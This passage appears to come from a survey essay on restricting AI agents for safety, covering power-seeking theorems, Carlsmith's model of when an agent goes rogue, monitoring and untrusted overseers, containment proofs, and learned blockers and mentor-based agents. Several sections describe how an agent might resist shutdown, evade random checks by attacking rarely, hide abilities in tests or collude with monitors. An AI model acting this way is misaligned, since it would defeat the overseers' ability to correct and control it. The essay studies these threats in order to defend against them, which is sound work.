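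That division is hard to get right elsewhere. TurnTrout notes that the agent would incur no penalty for passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, since the drive would still be classified as a drive. Nor would it incur one for deleting every file on the server, unless the designers count files as objects. An agent might also come to see a tiled floor as separate tiles, so that removing them no longer counts as breaking the floor. If the method discounts small shifts as sensor noise, the agent can avoid the penalty by causing damage slowly.

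Turner considers "clinginess" a more serious problem. The penalty applies to changes no matter who causes them, so the agent has a reason to stop people from making changes too, perhaps by locking objects away. He expected the method to help with short- and medium-term safety but doubted that it would still work in much more capable systems. An incomplete list could also leave people stuck with a tolerable but mediocre result. The agent could avoid this by proposing new entries for people to approve, but it would then benefit from talking them into it. Turner suggests making the agent indifferent to whether they approve.

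## Restricting agents more capable than their overseers

An allowlist protects people only if they can judge what they are approving. If they don't understand an agent's plans, the agent might get them to approve a catastrophic one. Whether it would try depends on its goals, and according to a long-standing argument, almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to escape its restrictions.

### Why many goals favour staying on

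The server agent's goal might be free space, faster web pages or tidier folder names. It could not achieve any of these if somebody switched it off, and an administrator's password would help with all three. Philosophers call staying on and obtaining the password *instrumental* goals, because they matter only for what they help to achieve. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that the same few instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

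Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of part of this thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start with a Markov decision process without a reward function, then ask which actions would be best under the largest share of possible reward functions.

Suppose the server agent can let someone switch it off, or it can stay on and settle permanently into job A or job B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them, so an agent that cares about the long run does best to stay on in the other four. With nine jobs and ten different rewards, staying on is best in 90% of the assignments.

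The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes being off the best outcome, exchanging the reward for being off with the reward for job A makes job A the best outcome. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so at least half of all the rearrangements favour staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this lower bound to three-quarters for one small environment. It also suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

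Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[*V**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V** is the highest return the agent can achieve from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s*, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The factor at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. An agent that can choose among *n* states to stay in, including its current one, has a power of *n*/(*n* + 1).

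### Whether the theorem applies to trained agents

The theorem covers optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. It also requires a symmetry between two actions, in which the futures available after one include a relabelled copy of the futures available after the other. This condition is strict, but easier to meet when the agent maximises its long-run average reward, because then only the states where it ends up matter.

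Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal and that designers don't choose reward functions at random, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

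In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that none of this shows that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. He says that more money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In his view, predicting a catastrophe requires showing that agents will want power enough to sacrifice everything else for it.

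Thorstad also constructs a counterexample called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If real agents would do that, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that the dream states are all much alike, then counting states doesn't predict its behaviour, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

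Thorstad's last objection is that counting the rearrangements of an agent's values that lead to a behavior doesn't establish how likely that behavior is. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values describes a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of actions increases the number of criminal rearrangements without making him any more likely to be a criminal.

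This is a good objection to using the theorem to estimate how often trained agents will seek power. But a designer has to deal with the particular goal their agent has. A server agent rewarded for every hour that the disk has free space has a reason to stay on, regardless of what would be optimal under other reward functions. Thorstad replies to such worries that language models understand instructions too well to pursue a badly specified goal regardless of the harm. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model will do with real tools after training on a flawed reward.

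### Comparing going rogue with complying

Carlsmith proposes comparing an agent's best rogue option with its best non-rogue one. This comparison doesn't assume that all agents tend to seek power. The value of the rogue option depends on its chance of success, how much the agent wants the resulting power, how much it dislikes the necessary means (such as lying), and how much it dislikes failing.

Suppose an agent values a successful escape at 100, a failed attempt at 0, and complying at 30. If an escape attempt has a 0.5 chance of success, its expected value is 50, so the agent tries to escape. If the overseers close the most reliable escape routes and reduce the chance to 0.2, the expected value falls to 20, and the agent complies even though some escape routes remain open.

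More generally, if success is worth *S*, failure *F* and compliance *C*, the agent goes rogue when its chance of success exceeds

(*C* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

| Success | Failure | Compliance | Goes rogue if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 30% |
| 100 | −50 | 30 | 53% |
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 30 | 3% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Partial restriction works badly on an agent that strongly wants power, or on one that gains nothing by complying, perhaps because it expects its developers to delete it anyway. Its effect, like that of a penalty, also depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to succeed. Even an agent that tries to take power and fails can do serious damage.

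Overseers could try to make failure worse for the agent by threatening to punish it. Carlsmith advises against this, partly because AI systems might matter morally and partly because he considers threats between powerful agents one of the worst ways the future could go wrong.

### Strategies that people cannot foresee or recognise

To reduce the chance that an agent escapes, its overseers have to find the possible escape routes. Carlsmith therefore worries most about superhuman strategies, which people may be unable to foresee or recognise. Even strategies that humans could invent may be too numerous to block. He imagines a skilled robber, hired to protect a painting, who realises that there are countless ways to steal it and that most look innocent until it is too late.

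Watching the agent is easier than blocking every route in advance, because the overseers only have to recognise the danger as it happens. But they may not have time to check every action. If an escape takes five actions and they check one action in a thousand at random, the chance that they check none of the five is 0.999⁵, or 99.5%. If it takes 1,000 actions, the chance is about 37%. Even if a check does raise an alert, the agent could still succeed by taking all 1,000 actions before anyone reads it.

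Even if the overseers check every action during an initial trial period, an agent that tries to escape on only a tiny fraction of its opportunities would probably do nothing suspicious during the trial. It could also hide its abilities in tests, so that the overseers underestimate what they need to block.

Overseers could use other AI systems to help. Carlsmith adopts a distinction between *trusted* systems, which people can assume are not working against them, and *untrusted* ones, such as another copy of the agent being supervised. Trusted systems may be too weak to recognise the danger, and untrusted ones may collude with the agent. One test for collusion is to show the untrusted overseer fake attacks and see whether it reports them. Tests of this kind work better on an overseer than on the agent itself, because the agent can ignore 999 opportunities to attack and act on the thousandth,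 while an overseer that wants an attack to succeed can't report 999 genuine attacks without ruining the plan.

Carlsmith doubts that any of these restrictions would reliably restrain a *superintelligence*, a system far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, without trusted, better-than-human help. He thinks restriction is most promising for earlier systems that can do useful research but can't overpower people. Those systems could help developers learn to shape the motives of later ones, a science he thinks will probably need to be mature by the time developers build a superintelligence. Partial restriction could still help at that stage by lowering the chance that an attempt to go rogue succeeds.

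### Making compliance more attractive

If the overseers can't reduce the chance of escape below 0.5, they can try to raise the value of complying from 30 to more than 50, perhaps by offering the agent resources, better working conditions or legal protections. Carlsmith suggests, for example, paying an agent for reporting its own misaligned goals or another system's, if people can verify the evidence independently.

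Legal protections could help even if every AI system receives them regardless of its behaviour. A successful rebellion would probably overthrow the legal system that provides the protections, so they are worth more to an agent that complies.

The reward offered has to be something the agent wants, which is hard to arrange if the developers don't understand its goals. The agent also has to believe the offer, but experimenters have already made false offers to AI systems. Carlsmith suggests setting aside a special channel for promises and never using it to lie. Rewards work best on an agent that is satisfied with modest resources. If other AI systems promise the agent a larger share for joining a takeover, developers might have to offer more.

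Rewarding agents for compliance, like restricting them, becomes less effective as they become more capable. If the chance of escape is 0.95, compliance has to be worth more than 95 to the agent, and a sufficiently dominant agent could take whatever people offered it. Rewards can also conflict with restrictions, since money or greater freedom may give an agent new ways to escape.

### The undecidability argument

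Bostrom was sceptical of *boxing*, which means confining an AI system physically or limiting its communication. He wrote, in a line Carlsmith quotes, that "sooner or later, it will out." Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, describe Bostrom's dilemma: even minimal communication can't be guaranteed safe, but complete isolation gives up the system's benefits. They also argue mathematically that containment is impossible even if people know exactly which rules would prevent harm.

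The proof uses the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. It follows that no checker can always tell whether a program would harm people, because such a checker could be used to solve the halting problem. For any program *T*, one could write a new program that runs *T* in isolation and then, if *T* ever stops, harms people. The new program is harmful exactly when *T* stops, so checking it for harm would determine whether *T* stops.

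The proof assumes that a superintelligent agent can run any program and that its input, the state of the world, can be arbitrarily complex. It also uses a demanding standard for containment, under which the overseers must stop the agent whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise.

A conservative restriction doesn't have to meet the second half of that standard. It can block anything it can't prove safe. Given the program in the proof, a conservative checker would find the harmful instruction, fail to show that the program never reaches it, and block the program. If *T* would have run forever, people lose a harmless program but nobody gets hurt.

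Compilers, which translate source code into a form a computer can run, already rely on this kind of restriction. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026), a physics paper that borrows from computability theory, explains that type systems restrict how programmers write programs so that a compiler can guarantee specific properties before the program runs.

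The same reply applies to *Rice's theorem*, a broader result that no program can decide any non-trivial property of how programs behave. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the theorem to argue against the verification of advanced AI, but notes that it doesn't cover properties of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states. Overseers can therefore check whether a program contains an instruction to open a network connection, even though they can't always tell whether the program would execute it.

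Overseers could also impose a time limit. A checker can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that long. If the overseers then halt the program, they don't need to know what it would have done later. Without a limit, even tiny programs can be hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a machine with five working states that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six that runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴.

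Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change. They may be right, but their theorem doesn't show this, because it doesn't measure how much useful work a conservative checker would allow. The abstract of their paper, as published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, claims only that total containment is impossible in principle. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument doesn't rule out practical work on the safety of future systems.

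A more serious problem is that a conservative checker needs a model of harm. The program in the proof contains an instruction labelled as harmful, whereas a real agent's instructions would send messages and move files without such labels. As with any shield, a proof that these actions are safe depends on the model, and a superhuman strategy might exploit something the model leaves out.

### Building only systems with bounded effects

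Developers could avoid having to contain an agent more capable than its overseers by not building one. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz proposes systems that are strong in the abilities their task needs and weak in those that would make them dangerous. This restricts an agent's abilities instead of its permissions. If an agent is bad at persuasion, its overseers don't have to anticipate every persuasive message it might send.

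One of the post's examples is an AI laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or miniature organs. It needs to understand the scientific literature, search through possible chemicals and run experiments. It should not understand human psychology well or be able to copy itself to another computer. A person or a conventional program would check every experiment before it started.

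For any such system, the designers would have to specify how large its effects could be and how reliably people could interrupt them, inside and outside its intended domain. They would deploy the system only if these limits ruled out unacceptable damage. The post cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an existing system that is very useful and can't cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

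Earlier proposals included "tool AI", which would only answer questions and leave all action to people. Critics objected that agents are more useful, so people would be tempted to turn the tools into agents. A bounded AI can act, but only within one domain.

Mateusz conjectures that useful and dangerous abilities can be separated, but this is uncertain. It seems plausible for protein structures but less so for software. The post would deny a programming agent the ability to introduce security holes deliberately, but a programmer who can't recognise a security hole will have trouble avoiding one. The post's evidence includes OpenAI's o1, which in early 2025 could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. An accidental weakness in one model doesn't show that designers can choose a weakness and preserve it as models improve.

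The proposal also excludes poorly understood domains with large risks, including safety research. This is a problem for Carlsmith's plan, which relies on AI systems to do that research. Mateusz acknowledges that bounded systems might still do parts of the research that people can check.

Perhaps the strongest objection, raised by a commenter on the post, is that other developers will build more powerful systems anyway. Mateusz replies that having useful bounded systems might change how developers weigh the risks and benefits of building unbounded ones, but admits that this won't be easy. If developers aren't swayed, a bounded drug-discovery system may still be safe and worth having, but it won't protect anybody from another company's agent.

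### Whether safeguards make the eventual failure worse

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safeguards can be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. Refusing is better, because the chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to fail eventually and is becoming more powerful, a safeguard that delays the failure makes the failure worse.

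The argument applies to partial restriction. If restrictions lower an agent's chance of escaping from 0.5 to 0.2, it complies for now. But as the agent becomes more capable, its chance may rise above 0.3 again, and it will then try to escape with more power than it had originally.

The argument compares only the first failure in each case. Suppose a failure in the first year does one unit of harm, the harm from a failure grows by 10% each year, and a safeguard reduces the annual chance of failure from 50% to 10%. The last column assumes that the system keeps operating and growing after each failure.

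| Safeguard | Expected harm from the first failure | Expected total harm over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Yes | 10.0 | 1.6 |

The safeguard makes the first failure about nine times as harmful but cuts total harm over ten years by 80%. It looks good over that period if people would carry on after an early failure, but bad if that failure would persuade them to stop permanently, because then only the first failure matters.

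Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Somebody who can save only the village should do so, even though the first disaster will then be a larger one. They reply that with AI the later disasters are not certain. A small disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one, while apparent safety might attract investment and bring the worst disaster sooner. But they define a "failure" as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, so even the early failure that would be preferable on their argument would be terrible.

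Optimists can deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that destruction, unlike safety, doesn't require precision. These points make perfect safety unlikely over a long enough period, but they don't show that developers must keep making the system more powerful. If its power stops growing, a later failure is no longer worse than an early one.

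Cappelen and colleagues partly concede the strongest reply in the case of restriction, which is that some safeguards limit the damage from a failure as well as making one less likely. Suppose the climber gets handles fixed to the rock instead of chalk. The handles make a fall less likely, and she can also grab them to slow herself down if she falls, so they could be a good idea even if they help her climb higher. Similarly, keeping the server's backups where the agent can't reach them removes some of the ways to cause a failure and limits the damage from one. The owners could still lose this benefit if they feel so well protected that they connect the agent to the payroll system too.

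## Deciding what to block when the dangers are unknown

Somebody has to realise that the agent might destroy the server's backups before they can think to move them out of its reach. A shield computed from a model of the environment has a similar limitation, since it blocks only the dangers in the model. Agents usually fill gaps in a model by trying an action and observing the result, but trying a fatal action causes the catastrophe that the shield is meant to prevent.

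Knowledge of what is dangerous has to come from a source such as a person who recognises the danger, an earlier accident or a simulation. Without it, the agent has to treat whatever it doesn't understand as possibly fatal.

### A person watching every action

*Trial without Error* tried the most direct solution in 2017, which was to have a human decide what to block. A researcher watched every frame while an agent learned to play an Atari game from scratch, with the game slowed down so that the researcher could keep up. If the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate the researcher's decisions. It then supervised the agent for 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

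Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games. With the Blocker, agents caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. The *Pong* Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Other agents received the penalty, but nobody blocked their actions. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain by causing a catastrophe, but the catastrophes continued. In *Pong*, this happened because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the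 agent always take its top-ranked action. A penalty that is large enough in theory can therefore fail because the agent has to incur it again from time to time to remember it.

The Blocker did worse in *Road Runner*, where the agent had a reason to get around it. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by moving on to the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The researchers suspect that this position looked too different from the Blocker's training examples. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in those examples and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths from 20 per 10,000 frames to one, compared with 50 without oversight.

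The human labour needed is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. The figures for *Pong* show how quickly this can grow:

| Agent under supervision | Seconds per observation | Observations per attempt | Examples needed | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.8 | 166 | 120 | about 4 hours |
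| Already avoids most catastrophes | 0.8 | 100,000 | 120 | about 110 days |

The safer the agent already is, the longer a person has to watch to collect examples of dangerous actions. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms to explore, the paper estimates that this would take at least a year. It suggests calling the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory, but then the program that decides when to call must never miss a new danger.

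These catastrophes were also easy to recognise, because the researcher could always avert them at the last moment. On the server, however, the overseer would have to object when the agent skips the backup, before anything looks wrong. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, warn that people may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. An administrator who always makes a backup may not know what the nightly clean-up does to files that have no backup.

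Recent work in robotics automates more of the overseer's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent learns alongside the robot when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over. This saves labour, but the second agent also has to learn about the dangers, so people still need to catch those it hasn't learned yet.

### Rejected commands, accidents and simulations

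Some machines already refuse dangerous commands. For example, a robot may have a temperature monitor that keeps its motors from overheating. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) shows how an agent can learn from these refusals without suffering the harm. To an ordinary learning agent, a rejected action seems to do nothing. The agent can still take the best action on the next step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, it values the rejected action only 1% below the best one and keeps trying the rejected action.

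Seurin and colleagues changed the training to push the estimated value of every rejected action below that of the allowed ones. A second network predicted which actions the safeguard would allow in situations the agent hadn't met. In a maze where only 3 of 15 actions worked in each room, a standard agent reached the exit about 20% of the time. The modified agent succeeded more often and attempted fewer forbidden actions. But it learned only the restrictions the safeguard already enforced, so someone still had to know which actions to block.

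An agent can also learn from accidents. The method in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* keeps a list of each state and action that caused a catastrophe, and blocks that action whenever the state recurs. Several agents can share their lists, so a fleet of cars could learn from one crash. In a small simulated environment, the method led to fewer catastrophes and higher rewards than a standard learning method and several safety methods, especially when agents shared their lists.

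The list never blocks a safe action, provided that its entries are correct, and never allows the same mistake twice. However, a mistake only counts as the same if it happens in exactly the same state, and states hardly ever recur exactly outside simple environments. A neural network could generalise from the list to similar states, but it might then block safe actions or allow a mistake that is already on the list. The paper suggests combining the list with a network. It also assumes that the agent finds out immediately which action was fatal.

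The list helps more when the same dangers recur. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of fatal mistake and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any run, for a total risk of about 1% per run. After 100 different kinds of accident, the list covers 100 kinds and the risk is still about 0.9%. If one kind accounted for most of the risk, blocking it after its first accident would remove most of the risk.

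Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, avoid even the first accident by having a person judge imaginary behaviour. Their system, ReQueST, starts with a model of how the environment responds to actions, which it can learn from safe demonstrations. It uses the model to invent trajectories, and the person rates each step. Several neural networks learn to predict the ratings. ReQueST looks for four types of trajectory:

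- those on which the networks disagree most, because a rating there is most informative
- those with the highest predicted ratings, in case the networks are overrating something bad
- those with the lowest predicted ratings, which are likely to include unsafe states
- those least like anything the person has already rated.

The agent starts to act only once the person is satisfied with the predictions. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap in the upper right. Training runs started at the lower left, so agents that learned by acting reached the goal quickly and never discovered the trap. When the researchers moved the start to the upper right, those agents crashed in most runs. ReQueST had generated trajectories through the trap, and with enough ratings its agent avoided the trap completely. ReQueST also beat the other methods in a car-racing game.

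A program supplied all the ratings in these tests, using a correct definition of what was unsafe. A human would have to recognise the danger in an imaginary trajectory, and the model would have to include that danger. If the model of the server leaves out the clean-up, the files will survive in the imaginary trajectory even though the backup was skipped, and the administrator will rate skipping it as harmless. Leike and Reddy acknowledge that good models are hard to get for visually complex environments.

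### Delegating to an advisor

An agent that asks for help when it needs it doesn't require constant supervision. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proved that this can work even in environments with *traps*, states that permanently reduce how much reward the agent can earn. Kosoy points out that standard algorithms designed to learn a wide range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Her agent has an extra action that lets an advisor act in its place while it watches.

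The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and what the advisor does in it. It picks one at random, giving likelier hypotheses a higher chance, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while before picking again. Before each action, it checks the rest of the list and delegates to the advisor if there is any remaining hypothesis under which the advisor would never take that action. It drops hypotheses that become sufficiently unlikely.

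Suppose the server agent has two hypotheses. Under the first, a nightly clean-up destroys old files, so the administrator never skips the backup. Under the second, there is no clean-up and she skips the backup half the time. Even if the agent considers the second much more likely, it won't skip the backup while the first is still on its list, and delegates to her instead. If she skips the backup even once, the first hypothesis is false and the agent may skip it too. If she makes ten backups in a row, the odds of the first hypothesis rise by a factor of 1,024, so the agent learns about the clean-up from what she avoids, without losing any files.

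Kosoy's theorem requires a "sane" advisor, who never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. The advisor can otherwise be mediocre, and the agent can eventually outperform it. As the agent plans further ahead, the bound on its average loss relative to the best possible policy approaches zero. Making the planning horizon 16 times longer halves this bound and only doubles the bound on how often the agent delegates to the advisor.

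The theorem covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses has to be true. The agent can outperform its advisor only by choosing better among actions the advisor sometimes takes, so, like a quantilizer, it can't find a safe plan that no human would try.

### How often the agent has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* does without a list of hypotheses about the environment. At each step *t*, the agent sees a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Let μₜ be the chance that its action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all *T* steps is then the product

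μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

A product heavily penalises small repeated risks. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step approach zero, so the total risk could keep growing. Here, the agent's total risk must approach the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help approaches zero.

The paper first proves that no algorithm can always achieve both. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a range split into 100,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 400,000. Knowing which action is safe in one section reveals nothing about the rest. A mentor who knows the safe action in every section never causes a catastrophe.

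An agent that runs for ten million steps and asks 10,000 questions learns about at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it takes the riskier action about 4.5 million times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000. Similar constructions exist for longer runs, with the risk of catastrophe approaching 100% unless the agent keeps asking questions at a steady rate.

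The agent can do better if its mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a rule for every combination of answers. For example, the class of rules that delete all files older than some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off would delete a newer file and keep an older one. In the example with sections, the VC dimension grows with the number of sections. A finite VC dimension is enough if situations arrive with some randomness, but the theorem requires a stricter condition if an adversary can pick each situation exactly.

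Similar situations must also call for similar actions. Formally, if the mentor's policy is π and *s* and *s′* are two situations,

|μ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μ(*s*, π(*s′*))| ≤ *L* · ‖*s* − *s′*‖.

In words, using the mentor's answer from *s′* in situation *s* adds a risk of at most *L* times the distance between them.

Under these conditions, a fairly simple algorithm works. The agent keeps a weight for each rule the mentor might be following, occasionally asks the mentor random questions, and lowers the weights of rules that give wrong answers. It uses these weights to pick a rule to follow. Before acting, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action, and asks for help if it can't find one. The weighting makes mistakes rare, and the check for a similar situation keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

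Plaut and colleagues later showed that such an agent also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor, even if it starts with no knowledge of the environment and is never reset. The agent never observes μ, so its behavior doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and the guarantee covers every definition that meets the conditions. One such definition treats drifting away from the states the mentor would have reached as a catastrophe, so the agent must avoid that too. It therefore ends up in states about as good as the mentor's and chooses similar actions there.

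The drawback is that the agent may ask many questions. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the bounds on the extra risk and on the share of steps where the agent asks a question both shrink roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). The table ignores constants and logarithms, so it shows how quickly the bounds improve, not how any particular agent would perform.

| Numbers describing a situation | Factor after 1 million steps | Steps needed to reach 1% |
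|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Describing an office or a server takes far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent existing data at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

They also assume that the agent can perfectly measure how unfamiliar a situation is, which is still a major unsolved problem. If the server agent's similarity measure ignores clean-up schedules, a server with a scheduled clean-up will look the same as familiar servers without one, and the agent won't ask.

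Even a perfect measure would only make the agent about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole period, the agent's risk may be close to 10%. The earlier paper therefore recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that it may be better not to use the agent if no such mentor exists. This is a serious restriction for agents more capable than people, because there may be nobody who knows the safe answers to their questions.

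### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that is cautious even about dangers its mentor hasn't shown it. The agent has a set of *world-models*, each predicting what will happen after any series of actions, and updates their probabilities as it gains experience. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a fraction β. Then it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among those models.

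Suppose the server agent considers three models. In the first, a colleague has a copy of the files. In the second, nobody has a copy and the clean-up will destroy the files unless the agent makes a backup. In the third, a colleague has a copy, but the backup program is faulty and would destroy every copy. The agent can also hand the job to the administrator, which is worth only 5 because it takes up her time.

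| Choice | First model (90%) | Second model (8%) | Third model (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the backup | 10 | −20 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Make the backup | 8 | 8 | −20 | 7.4 |
| Ask the administrator | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the average skips the backup. So does a pessimistic agent with β = 0.85, because it considers only the first model. With β = 0.95 it also considers the second model and makes the backup. With β = 0.99 it considers all three models and asks, because asking has the best worst case.

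In Cohen and Hutter's full rule for asking, the agent picks a world-model and a model of its mentor at random, weighted by their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It hands control to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero.

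The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. The designers choose how complex an event the guarantee should cover. For any event within that limit, a suitable set of models and a high enough β make the agent very unlikely ever to cause its first occurrence. The designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it.

This works because for every new event, there is a world-model that matches reality until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no evidence counts against that model. With β high enough, the agent always includes this model and avoids the event. Here the untestable hypothesis makes the agent more careful, but Cohen and colleagues later used the same kind of hypothesis to show that imitators can't always restrain an agent.

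The mentor can still cause the event, after which it is no longer unprecedented. The guarantee also applies equally to all new events, so it can prevent useful discoveries as well as disasters. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which planning for the worst possible case did more harm than good, whereas β lets designers leave out the least likely models. The exact method takes too much computation to be practical, and the true world-model must be in the agent's set of models.

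### Rejecting actions with a plausible risk of harm

The pessimistic agent is cautious because of how it ranks its options. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, proposes giving the same kind of caution to a separate blocker, which could restrain an agent whatever its preferences. The blocker keeps a set of theories about the world and updates their probabilities as data come in. It rejects an action if any plausible theory gives that action too high a probability of harm.

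This is safe only if the blocker doesn't discard the true theory. The proof relies on the fact that the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below a fraction δ of its starting value. Suppose it starts at 1% and the designers choose δ = 5%. With 95% confidence, its probability never falls below 0.05%, so the blocker can ignore theories below that level. The highest risk that any remaining theory assigns to an action is then at least as high as the true risk at every step.

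On the server, a theory that the clean-up will destroy the files might have a probability of only 0.1%. That is still above the cut-off, so the blocker stops the agent from skipping the backup.

The designers don't know which theory is true, so they have to guess the probability it started with. If they guess 0.01% instead of 1%, the cut-off falls from 0.05% to 0.0005% and the blocker has to consider many more theories. The paper also proves a bound without a fixed cut-off. It multiplies each theory's probability by the risk it predicts, takes the largest result and divides it by the same 0.05%. A one-in-a-million theory that predicts certain harm then counts as a 0.2% risk. However, an almost certain theory that predicts a one-in-a-million risk also counts as nearly 0.2%, so this bound can greatly exaggerate well-understood risks.

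In 2024, David Dalrymple, Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a broader research programme called *Guaranteed Safe AI*. It combines a model of the world, a precise specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an AI system meets the specification in that model. The verifier should produce a proof, or at least an upper limit on the probability of failure. This extends the idea of a computed shield from a water tank to factories, power grids and perhaps the whole economy.

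As with any shield, the guarantee depends on how accurate the world-model is. Including several competing theories helps if one of them is correct. If none is, a better verifier only makes people more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Caution and paralysis

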